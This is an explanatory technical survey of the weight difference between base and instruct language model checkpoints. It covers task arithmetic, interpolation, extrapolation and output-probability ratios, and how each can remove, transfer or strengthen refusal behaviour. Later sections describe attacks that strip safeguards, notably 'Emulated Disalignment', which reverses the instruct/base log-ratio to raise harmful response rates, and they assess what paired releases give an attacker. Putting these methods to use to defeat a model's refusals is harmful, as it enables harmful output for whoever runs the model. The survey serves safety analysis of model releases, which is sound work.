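# How the weight difference between base and instruct models can remove, transfer or protect safety behaviour

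## What a base checkpoint and its instruct version are, and what the difference between them contains

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. The network learns its weights, billions of numbers that determine its output, during training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download their checkpoints. For each model, many publish both a base checkpoint, which only continues text, and an instruct checkpoint (or chat model), which they have trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones.

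The two checkpoints have the same layout, so anyone can subtract each weight in one from the matching weight in the other. The difference contains every change that the further training made to the weights. Researchers have added it to other models to give them assistant behaviour, split it into parts, and used it to repair models that had lost their refusals. Someone could also use it to remove refusals. That person would already have the instruct checkpoint, so the safety question is how much more easily they could remove refusals if they also had the base checkpoint. That depends first on what the difference contains.

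### From raw text to an assistant

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually well-documented model family, for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints of every stage. The smaller Olmo 3 model has seven billion weights. Its pre-training used roughly 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected mathematics, code and question answering, and 50 billion tokens to prepare the model for long documents. The base is the checkpoint at the end of these three stages.

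Post-training then turns the base into an assistant, usually in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of requests paired with good answers. Preference optimisation takes two answers to the same request and adjusts the weights to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. The most common algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can include examples of refusal in any of these stages, alongside the other behaviour they want from the assistant.

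Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the Olmo 3 checkpoints through these stages. For the instruct model, they count about 2.2 million examples in supervised fine-tuning, 260,000 answer pairs in DPO and 105,000 prompts in reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training of the whole Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, under 1 percent of the number used to train the base model.

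### What the subtraction gives

Write $\theta_{\text{base}}$ for the list of all weights in the base checkpoint and $\theta_{\text{instruct}}$ for the same list in the instruct checkpoint. The weight difference is

$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

If a weight is 0.31 in the base checkpoint and 0.28 in the instruct checkpoint, its entry in $\Delta$ is −0.03. Adding $\Delta$ to the base gives the instruct checkpoint again. The same subtraction works for any fine-tuned model and its starting point, and the result is generally called a task vector. When someone adds $\Delta$ to a different model to turn it into an assistant, $\Delta$ is usually called a chat vector.

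With the intermediate checkpoints in hand, the difference splits exactly into one term per stage:

$$\Delta = (\theta_{\text{SFT}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + (\theta_{\text{DPO}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}}) + (\theta_{\text{RL}} - \theta_{\text{DPO}}).$$

Olmo 3 allows this calculation. When a developer publishes only the base and final checkpoints, outsiders can calculate only the total difference, and some models have no published base to subtract. Even dividing the difference by training stage doesn't separate it by behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 Instruct started from a checkpoint already trained on 2.3 million worked reasoning traces, and used data with the traces removed. The total difference therefore includes both a large round of reasoning training and the later training that taught the model to answer without writing out its reasoning.

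So $\Delta$ is a mixture, and the Olmo 3 work gives some idea of what it contains. The most mechanical part is chat format. Assistants rely on special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and a base model may never have been trained on them. When Ettinger and colleagues included these tokens in midtraining, the base model output them in the wrong places. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. They left the tokens for supervised fine-tuning, so the weight difference contains everything Olmo 3 Instruct learned about them.

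The difference also includes reliability. Karouzos and colleagues report that the base model solves 56 percent of GSM8K problems in a single try and the reasoning version solves 93 percent. Given 16 tries per problem, every model they tested finds a correct answer to between 94 and 97 percent, so on this kind of problem post-training mostly made the model more consistent at solving problems it could already solve sometimes.

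Post-training also made the answers more alike. The same researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Olmo 3 Instruct kept 34 percent of the base model's variety. Supervised fine-tuning had removed 38 percentage points, DPO 23 and reinforcement learning 5. Making the reasoning version answer without its reasoning did not restore the variety, so the loss is in the weights and transfers with the weight difference.

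The difference also includes tone, brevity and the ability to call software tools, all of which Olmo 3's post-training data target, so refusal appears to be one of many behaviours it contains. Subtracting the whole difference to get rid of refusals therefore removes the assistant behaviour too, and adding it to get refusals brings in all the other changes. The term "safety vector" refers to a narrower difference, constructed to contain safety behaviour and as little else as possible.

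A few hundred examples can be enough to teach a base model to refuse harmful requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base checkpoints, each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. One of the four, Llama-3.1-8B, then complied with only 2 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. The safety answers consisted of a stock refusal sentence followed by a reason. A model trained on both answered just 39 percent of the harmless questions in XSTest, which are questions that only look dangerous. When Kim and Kim removed the stock sentence and trained on the reasons alone, that figure rose to 71 percent. Compliance with AdvBench stayed at 2 percent, though it rose from 2 to 6 percent on a second harmful set. Two weight differences can therefore give nearly the same results on a test of harmful requests and still contain quite different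 refusal behaviour.

### Base checkpoints that have already met an assistant

The formula treats the base as the state before any assistant training, but this is often not quite true. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in Olmo 3's midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. At equal token counts, the model trained with these data scored higher on every group of base-model tests, averaging 50.7 against 48.8 without them.

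Midtraining commonly includes instruction data. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the published midtraining datasets of five models, and four of the five include instruction or question-and-answer collections. MiniCPM's include UltraChat, a set of chat dialogues. The survey also describes Nemotron-4, which was trained on a small amount of alignment-style question answering before post-training.

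For such models, $\Delta$ leaves out the assistant behaviour the base model had already learned. That may include some refusals, since some base models refuse harmful requests without any safety training. The amount left out will differ between model families, so comparing the sizes of their differences calls for caution.

### Directions, rank and low-rank updates

Most of the methods for working with the difference use a few ideas from linear algebra. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, represents each token of its input as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

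$$x_{\text{next}} = x + f(x).$$

The residual stream is a running total that every layer reads from and adds to, so it is a natural place to look for what the model has computed so far. A direction in the residual stream is a vector $r$ of length one, and the dot product $r \cdot x$ measures how much of a residual stream vector $x$ lies along it. The refusal direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones and drives the model to refuse.

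Inside $f$ the work is mostly multiplication by weight matrices. If post-training changed a matrix $W$ by an amount $\Delta W$, then for the same input $x$ the matrix's output changes by $\Delta W x$. The rank of $\Delta W$ is the number of independent directions that this change can take. The simplest case is rank one:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 6 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

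The matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8) has rank one because its second row is twice its first. Multiplying it by an input takes the dot product of the input with (3, 4) and scales (1, 2) by the result. The input (1, 0) gives (3, 6) and the input (0, 1) gives (4, 8), both multiples of (1, 2). The input (4, −3) gives (0, 0) because it is at right angles to (3, 4). A rank-one change to a weight matrix works the same way, adding a multiple of one fixed direction to the output in proportion to how far the input lies along another.

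Singular value decomposition, or SVD, breaks any matrix into a sum of such rules:

$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

The reading directions $v_i$ are at right angles to one another, as are the writing directions $u_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ give the strength of each rule, largest first. The matrix above has a single nonzero singular value, about 11.2. Keeping only the first $k$ terms gives the closest possible matrix of rank $k$. Researchers truncate weight differences this way, and if a few terms reproduce a behaviour, the behaviour needed only a few directions per matrix.

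LoRA (low-rank adaptation) limits the rank of the weight update during training. It freezes $W$ and learns $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide, so the rank of the product can't exceed their shared inner dimension. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 LoRA update for it has about 131,000. Kim and Kim trained their models with QLoRA, a variant that saves memory by compressing the frozen weights, so a low-rank update was enough to give their base checkpoints working refusals. This doesn't establish whether a developer's full post-training puts refusal into equally few directions, because ordinary fine-tuning can change every direction at once.

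### How researchers count refusals

The most common measure of whether safeguards have been removed or restored is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The term applies to attacks that edit a model's weights as well as those that use trick prompts. There are two main ways to decide which responses count as refusals.

Keyword matching searches each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and takes almost no compute. A judge model is a second language model that reads the request and the response and returns a label. Some researchers prompt a large general model to do this, and others use a small model trained for it, such as WildGuard or Llama Guard.

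Papers also define refusal differently. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts a response as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that helps with the request, even when it opens with an apology. It counts everything else as refusal, including gibberish. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a response as refusal if the assistant declines in any sentence, even if the forbidden content follows. The two rules therefore give opposite labels to a response that apologises and then complies.

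To test a scoring method, researchers compare it with human labels. Raw agreement can mislead, since a method that always answers "refusal" will agree with humans most of the time if most responses are refusals. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) gives the formula as

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

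*Look Before You Steer* (2026), for example, compares keyword matching with an independent judge on 160 responses. The two agreed on 46 refusals and 79 non-refusals, so observed agreement is 125 out of 160, or 0.78. The keywords flagged one response that the judge did not, and missed 34 of the judge's 80 refusals. Chance agreement is 0.50, because the judge called exactly half of the responses refusals. Kappa is then 0.28 divided by 0.50, or about 0.56. A keyword match is nearly always a real refusal, but the keywords miss many refusals that are phrased differently.

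*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), a study of weight edits that delete refusal, cites SORRY-Bench's kappa values for keyword matching and WildGuard. These values measure agreement with human labels. For SORRY-Bench, six members of Xie and colleagues' team labelled 7,040 responses, and the team kept 4,400 of the labels for testing. Keyword matching reached a kappa of 0.373 on these and WildGuard 0.606, while models with seven or eight billion weights that the team fine-tuned on the remaining labels reached about 0.81.

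The figures differ on other test sets. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports a check on 200 responses from 32 models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) covers responses to the 450 XSTest prompts, and *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) covers 97 responses from attack experiments.

| Source of the human labels | Keyword matching (kappa) | Judge model (kappa) |
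|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 0.37 | WildGuard 0.61; fine-tuned small judges about 0.81 |
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 0.54 | SORRY-Bench's judge 0.80 |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 0.80 | WildGuard 0.93 |
| *Which Words a Model Fears* | – | GuardReasoner-8B 0.90 |
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | – | Llama Guard 3 0.90 |

WildGuard scores 0.61 on SORRY-Bench and 0.93 on XSTest, and differences in the responses it had to judge probably explain most of the gap. Half of the SORRY-Bench test responses are replies to requests that the team had translated, encoded or rewritten to be more persuasive, and models often replied to these with nonsense or just repeated the question. The XSTest comparison used plain prompts and kept only the responses on which the human annotators agreed, which removed the hard cases. The 0.61 score is therefore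 a reasonable guide to WildGuard's accuracy on messy output, but it is too pessimistic for ordinary chat.

Edited models can produce messy output. In *Look Before You Steer*, the keyword method's agreement with the judge fell to 50 percent at the strongest intervention, where the model repeated itself and so produced no refusal phrases. A keyword count would record those responses as successful attacks. Young found that keyword counts and WildGuard differed by an average of 7 percentage points per model, with neither consistently higher, and notes that nobody has validated WildGuard against human labels on edited models. This evidence makes a gap of a few points between two edited models hard to trust, but a drop from near-total refusal to almost none is more credible.

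A refusal count also doesn't measure harm. A model can respond safely without refusing, for instance by steering the user towards help, or comply with an answer too poor to be useful. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese-language questions, finds that refusal rates alone do not explain which of four recent models give the most unsafe responses.

### How far apart the checkpoints score

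*LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) contains the broadest comparison of base and instruct pairs. It tested the base and instruct checkpoints of 13 Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on safety prompts in five languages, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The base checkpoints gave safe responses 60.5 to 88.0 percent of the time, and the instruct checkpoints 87.5 to 99.1 percent. The average gain was about 26 points, ranging from 35 for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 10 for Qwen2.5-32B, whose base checkpoint was already at 88 percent.

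The base models' safety scores may be too high, because a base model can continue a harmful question with more questions instead of answering it, and a judge may well rate the result as safe. The judge also missed some unsafe responses, and its macro F1 score against human labels (an accuracy measure that weights the safe and unsafe classes equally) was 84 percent. The direction of the result is still clear enough, since the instruct checkpoint was rated safer in all 13 pairs.

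Instruct models differ from one another in safety about as much as they differ from their bases. Of the 56 models in SORRY-Bench, the strictest fulfilled fewer than 10 percent of the unsafe requests and eight fulfilled more than half. Meta's 70-billion-weight model fulfilled 12 percent in the Llama 2 generation and 35 percent in Llama 3, so newer releases aren't always stricter. The spread has persisted into 2026. *Who Judges the Judges?* reports unsafe response rates ranging from 11 percent for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to 28 percent for Kimi-K2.5. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), 14 models have average scores between 0.17 and 1.00, where 0 means full compliance and 1 means refusing everything.

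Friedrich and colleagues found that Aya-23-8B, an instruction-tuned model from Cohere, averaged about 66 percent safe responses across the five languages, lower than the 71 percent for the base checkpoint of Llama-3-8B. How much safety behaviour a weight difference contains depends on what the developer chose to train, and the difference for a model like Aya-23-8B may contain little refusal behaviour to remove or transfer.

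## Adding, subtracting and scaling the difference, in weights and in output probabilities

The simplest ways to use a weight difference are to add it to a model or subtract it, with or without first multiplying it by a number. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) studied these operations together in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* and called them task arithmetic. Similar operations can be applied to the probabilities that two models assign to the next token, and the best-known attack that needs a paired release of base and instruct models works on these probabilities.

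### Task arithmetic

For a task vector $\tau$, every edit that Ilharco and colleagues make has the form

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda \tau,$$

where $\lambda$ is a scaling factor that they choose by testing several values on held-out data. A negative $\lambda$ should make a model worse at the task. Adding several task vectors at once should give one model that can do all the tasks.

Their best-known test of negation, from 2022, used GPT-2 Large, which was already an old model. They fine-tuned it on online comments with high toxicity scores until a classifier marked 57 percent of its outputs as toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 percent. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9 on Wikipedia.

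The comparisons make the result more convincing. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced toxic outputs only to 1.8 percent and raised perplexity further, to 17.2. Training the model directly to get worse at predicting toxic comments eliminated toxic outputs, but it raised perplexity above ten billion, which made the model unusable.

Addition also worked. Adding two task vectors to CLIP, a model that matches images to text, produced a single model that kept on average 98.9 percent of the accuracy of two separate specialised models. Adding all eight task vectors kept 91.2 percent.

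In the toxicity experiment, the team trained a narrow behaviour into the model in order to subtract it. A base-to-instruct difference is much broader, so the same result may not hold for refusals.

### Why it works, and where it breaks

There is no complete theory of why adding weights should work at all in a nonlinear network. The usual explanation starts from the fact that fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, survey the evidence that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually sit in one connected region of low loss, where loss is the error that training minimises. The straight line between two such models then stays in that region. They give a bound for the midpoint, which in slightly different notation is

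$$\ell\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\ell(\theta_1)+\ell(\theta_2)\big) + \tfrac{K}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $K$ limits how sharply it can curve. The penalty for averaging grows with the square of the distance between the models, so it is small for models that have stayed close together. This is a statement about average loss, though. A model's refusals could change a lot while its average loss hardly moves.

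A shared starting point also keeps hidden units in corresponding positions, because fine-tuning mostly preserves the order set in pre-training. That order is arbitrary, since reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks trained separately from scratch will therefore have their units in unrelated orders, and adding their weights mixes units that have different functions.

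A third part of the explanation is that small weight changes have roughly linear effects, so half the change gives about half the effect and two changes add up. Adding changes works better if they also point in different directions. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks were nearly orthogonal (at right angles), with more overlap between related tasks such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers.

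Task vectors can overlap more in language models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) repeated the toxicity experiment on Llama-2-7B and found that plain negation didn't reduce toxicity effectively. It attributes this to components the toxic vector shared with vectors for unrelated tasks, so that subtracting it also damaged general ability. Removing the shared components before subtracting worked better. Similarly, *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning an instruct model on a new task also reinforces instruction-following, so the task vector contains both. Its method gives less weight to the layers where the change most resembles the base-to-instruct difference.

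These results suggest that subtracting $\Delta$ to remove refusals could also harm general ability. If a vector from toxic fine-tuning already overlaps with general ability, a vector from the whole of post-training must overlap with it much more.

### One row of weights

Take one row of a weight matrix, with only two entries. In the base checkpoint it is (1.0, 0.5) and in the instruct checkpoint (1.2, 0.1), so the difference is (0.2, −0.4). Adding $\lambda$ times the difference to the base row gives a line of possible models:

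| $\lambda$ | Row | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 0.5) | base checkpoint |
| 0.5 | (1.1, 0.3) | halfway blend |
| 1 | (1.2, 0.1) | instruct checkpoint |
| 1.5 | (1.3, −0.1) | extrapolation past the instruct checkpoint |

Subtracting the full difference from the instruct row gives (1.2, 0.1) − (0.2, −0.4) = (1.0, 0.5), which is the base row. The same is true of every other row in the network, so an attacker who subtracts the full difference from the instruct checkpoint gets the base checkpoint, which the developer has already published.

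An attacker gains from weight arithmetic only if some point on the line suits their purposes better than either end. Going past the base, to negative $\lambda$, doesn't look promising, because it pushes the model away from everything it learned in post-training, including how to follow a request. Blends look more promising, because behaviour need not change evenly along the line. For the input (1, 1), the row's output does change evenly, from 1.5 in the base to 1.4 halfway and 1.3 in the instruct model. But a real network passes such outputs through dozens of layers with nonlinear functions in between, so some behaviours may disappear sooner than others.

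### Between the two checkpoints

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured refusals along this line for Llama-2-7B and its chat version. At each step they gave the blended model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted refusals by keyword. As expected, the attack success rate was far lower at the chat end. It was more surprising that blends close to the chat model were as safe as the chat model itself. Other researchers had broken Llama-2-chat's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, so Peng and colleagues had thought that any small change to the chat model's weights might make it less safe.

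They then moved the weights of four chat models in random directions and saw a similar pattern. Safety held up to a certain distance and then collapsed abruptly, while general ability declined gradually. They call the region where safety holds a "safety basin". Fine-tuning on harmful examples moves the model out of it.

Refusal counts at the base model's end of the line are hard to interpret because they rely on keywords. When given the chat model's prompt format, the base model sometimes repeated the system prompt, and the keyword counter recorded this as a refusal.

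Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended newer pairs for a different reason. Post-training makes models overconfident, and they wanted to undo this without losing the assistant. They mostly used a form of interpolation that follows an arc, but straight lines gave similar results. For Gemma 3 12B they report:

| Test | Base | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.9$ | Instruct |
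|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 19.4 | 47.5 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 42.4 | 44.1 | 41.4 | 39.8 |
| ToxiGen (higher is safer) | 43.2 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | 56.2 | 58.8 | 58.3 | 56.4 |

The behaviours change at different rates. At $\lambda = 0.9$ the model still follows instructions about as well as the instruct checkpoint, but it has lost 28 of the 43 points that post-training added on ToxiGen. In Qwen2.5-7B the same blend lost the whole gain, with the ToxiGen score falling from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the base model's 60.3.

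This result probably doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues' flat region, because the two tests probably measure different things. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of generated toxicity, but they ran their evaluations with the standard LM Evaluation Harness, whose ToxiGen task tests whether a model can identify hateful statements. Gemma's score stays at exactly 43.2 for every blend up to $\lambda = 0.3$, as expected from a model that gives the same answer every time. The drop may therefore reflect a loss of skill at labelling hate speech, and it is weak evidence about whether the blends would refuse a harmful request. Peng and colleagues' curve is better evidence on refusals, though it covers only a single 2023 model.

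*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) also found gradual change when moving the weights from a model with weaker safety training towards one with stronger safety training. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) slowly became less successful, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was maintained.

Hu and colleagues argue that blending adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and any blend is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". Nothing mathematically guarantees this, and their own Qwen results are a mild counterexample because every blend scored one to three points below the base on ToxiGen. The argument also leaves out competence. A blend can follow instructions much better than the base and score slightly higher than either parent on knowledge tests, as the MMLU-Pro and WMDP rows show. If such a blend had also lost its refusals, it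 would be more useful to an attacker than the base. Neither ToxiGen nor WMDP measures refusals, so these results don't show whether such blends exist.

### Past the instruct checkpoint

Scaling up the whole weight difference, to move a model further in the direction from base to instruct, fails as a way to make it safer and more helpful. When Hu and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 12B, the IFEval score fell from 77.1 to 75.4 at $\lambda = 1.1$ and to 10.4 at $\lambda = 2$, lower than the base model's. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 55.8 percent to 0.6 percent.

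Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, got better results by extrapolating only part of the difference. Their method, ExPO, starts from the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and the one after preference training (DPO or reinforcement learning):

$$\theta_{\text{ExPO}} = \theta_{\text{pref}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{pref}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}}).$$

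It therefore scales up the later stages of post-training but not the supervised stage. This relies on a first-order approximation, in which a small further step should improve alignment if alignment was still improving in this direction when training stopped. Preference training usually penalises large departures from the starting model, so it may well stop before that improvement ends.

Zheng and colleagues tested ExPO on twelve open models, using a separate reward model to choose $\alpha$. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The win rate of the largest, Tülu 2 70B, adjusted for answer length, rose from 21.2 to 25.7 percent. In a controlled experiment, ExPO raised the score of a model trained on only 20 percent of the preference data from 12.9 to 21.3 percent, while a model trained on all the data scored 17.3 percent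 without ExPO.

The gains depend on the two checkpoints being consecutive stages of one training run. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from the Mistral 7B base through its instruct version, the results got worse. They suggest this is because supervised fine-tuning doesn't optimise for human preference, so moving further in the same direction doesn't steadily improve the model. Extrapolating between two instruct models built on different bases made the model collapse. ExPO can also exaggerate flaws in the training. A model that had begun to learn to give longer answers soon gave much longer ones without getting better.

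None of the benchmarks in the main ExPO results measures refusals, so those results are evidence about helpfulness and general quality. ExPO is also hard to apply to the best-known models, because an ordinary release of a base and instruct pair doesn't include the intermediate supervised checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues note that Llama, Gemma and Qwen were released without it. LoX, a later method for protecting safety training, extrapolates a narrower part of the change.

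### The difference as an implicit reward

Someone with both checkpoints can also leave the weights unchanged and compare the probabilities the two models give to each possible next token. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) showed how to use this comparison to score answers.

Suppose that post-training had chosen a model $\pi$ to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ for giving answer $y$ to request $x$, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. For each request, it would maximise

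$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The sum of the logarithmic terms is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The probabilities must add up to one. At the maximum, therefore, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y \mid x)$ must equal the same constant $c$ for every answer:

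$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} - \beta = c.$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the best possible model, which here is the instruct model:

$$\pi_{\text{instruct}}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{instruct}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

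The last term is the same for every answer to a given request, so the log-ratio of the two models ranks the answers in the same order as the reward. If the instruct model gives an answer a higher probability than the base model does, post-training favoured it.

The derivation also works in reverse. For any fine-tuned model and its base, the log-ratio is a reward for which the fine-tuned model is the best solution, even if the developer didn't use reinforcement learning. This implicit reward covers everything post-training changed, including format, tone and length, so, like $\Delta$, it doesn't isolate safety.

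Mitchell and colleagues used the idea to combine models of different sizes, which they call emulated fine-tuning. They multiply a large base model's probabilities by the ratio from a small pair:

$$p(y_t) \propto \pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{base}}(y_t)\,\frac{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{instruct}}(y_t)}{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{base}}(y_t)}.$$

In effect, the method moves assistant behaviour to another model without editing any weights. It adjusts output probabilities one token at a time, because adding up the probabilities of all possible answers is infeasible. This is an approximation, since the exact formula applies to whole answers. In tests on Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon models, judged by GPT-4, a large base model guided by a small base model and its fine-tuned version achieved nearly 70 percent of the gain in factual accuracy that the large fine-tuned model had over the small one. Scaling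 up fine-tuning mainly improved helpfulness.

### Amplifying a refusal

Someone can also use the ratio to strengthen the instruct model's own behaviour. Treat the response to a harmful request as a choice between refusing and answering. Say the base model refuses with probability 0.2 and the instruct model with probability 0.9. Amplifying the ratio once means multiplying the instruct model's probabilities by it one more time:

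$$\text{refuse: } 0.9 \times \frac{0.9}{0.2} = 4.05, \qquad \text{answer: } 0.1\times\frac{0.1}{0.8} = 0.0125.$$

Dividing by the total gives a refusal probability of 4.05 / 4.0625, or about 0.997, so the chance of a harmful answer drops from one in ten to about one in 300.

The same step also makes unnecessary refusals more common, because it applies the ratio to all refusals, justified or not. If the base model refuses a harmless question 2 percent of the time and the instruct model 5 percent, amplifying once raises the figure to about 12 percent.

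Some recent work mixes output probabilities to protect a model. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) uses a small model to guide a larger one, even when the two have different vocabularies. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.4 percent of AdvBench requests, by keyword count, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the helper, and 69.4 percent with the base checkpoint of the same helper. The gap was larger on a set of harmful requests that come with background text, where the rates were 79.0 and 38.7 percent. The two helpers differ only in post-training, so the gap is a fairly direct measure of what that post-training contributed. Much of the protection came from the way the method selects among candidate continuations, which worked even with the base helper. Refusals of harmless questions were similar with both helpers, at 22 and 25 percent.

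### How the two kinds of arithmetic are related

Adding weights and multiplying probabilities look like different operations, but for small changes they are nearly the same. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, show this with a first-order expansion around the base weights. For a candidate token $v$,

$$\log P(v;\theta_{\text{instruct}}) - \log P(v;\theta_{\text{base}}) \approx \Delta^{\top}\nabla_\theta \log P(v;\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

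The left side is the log-ratio. The right side is the weight difference multiplied by the gradient, where the gradient is the direction in weight space that would make $v$ more likely. A token gets a high score if the weight change needed to raise its probability is similar to the change post-training made.

If the approximation held everywhere, a model with weights $\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\Delta$ would behave like the base model with $\lambda$ times the log-ratio applied. In the refusal example, $\lambda = 0.5$ would give a refusal probability of 0.6, and $\lambda = 2$ would give 0.997. But the approximation fails badly for large weight changes, and Hu and colleagues found that Gemma was barely functional at $\lambda = 2$. Output arithmetic is easier to control, because each model runs with intact weights and the person running them can exclude implausible tokens.

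Ichinose and colleagues use that advantage in their method, CoDIT, which writes training answers by contrastive decoding, or generating text from the difference between two models. Among the tokens that are already likely under the instruct model, CoDIT chooses those whose probability is highest relative to the base model. They then train a third model on the answers. They interpret this as distilling the chat vector into text, which removes the need for both models to have the same architecture.

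They produced about 250,000 answers from each of three teachers (two Qwen3 models and Gemma 3 27B) and trained three students on them. On WildBench, a set of real user requests, students trained on the contrastive answers beat students trained on the teacher's ordinary answers in all nine teacher-student pairings. On MT-Bench, which has only 80 test dialogues, they did so in five of the nine. A judge model rated the two sets of answers about equally good, so better writing probably doesn't explain the gains. Training on the contrastive answers also changed the students' weights in a direction closer to the teacher's chat vector, which supports the interpretation. The benchmarks measure instruction-following, so it is still unclear how well refusals transfer this way.

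### Reversing the sign

The log-ratio is higher for answers that post-training favoured, so reversing its sign favours the answers that post-training suppressed. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this as an attack in *Emulated Disalignment*. The attack needs no training, only the full output probabilities of both models and a shared vocabulary. Open-weight pairs usually meet both conditions.

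They tested four families of models with about seven billion weights each, on three sets of user requests. Each set had a harmless and a harmful half, and two automatic judges scored the responses, which makes 48 combinations of model family, requests and judge. The attack had the highest harmful rate in 43 of them. The average rates for each family, over harmless and harmful requests together, were:

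| Family | Instruct model, prompted (%) | Base model, prompted (%) | Contrast using the base alone (%) | Emulated Disalignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 |
| Llama 2 | 2.1 | 21.3 | 28.0 | 37.0 |
| Mistral | 11.1 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 27.0 |
| Alpaca | 9.0 | 27.4 | 47.5 | 57.6 |

Zhou and colleagues say that the attack doubles the harmfulness of the base models. The increase ranges from 1.6 times for Llama 1 to 2.1 times for Alpaca. Subtracting weights cannot achieve this, because subtracting the full weight difference only gets back to the base model.

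The fourth column is more useful for the question of paired releases, though, because it shows a similar contrast that someone could make with the base model alone. Access to the instruct model added a further 6 to 10 points. For Llama 2, the full attack gained 15.7 points over the prompted base model, and 6.7 of these were available without the instruct model.

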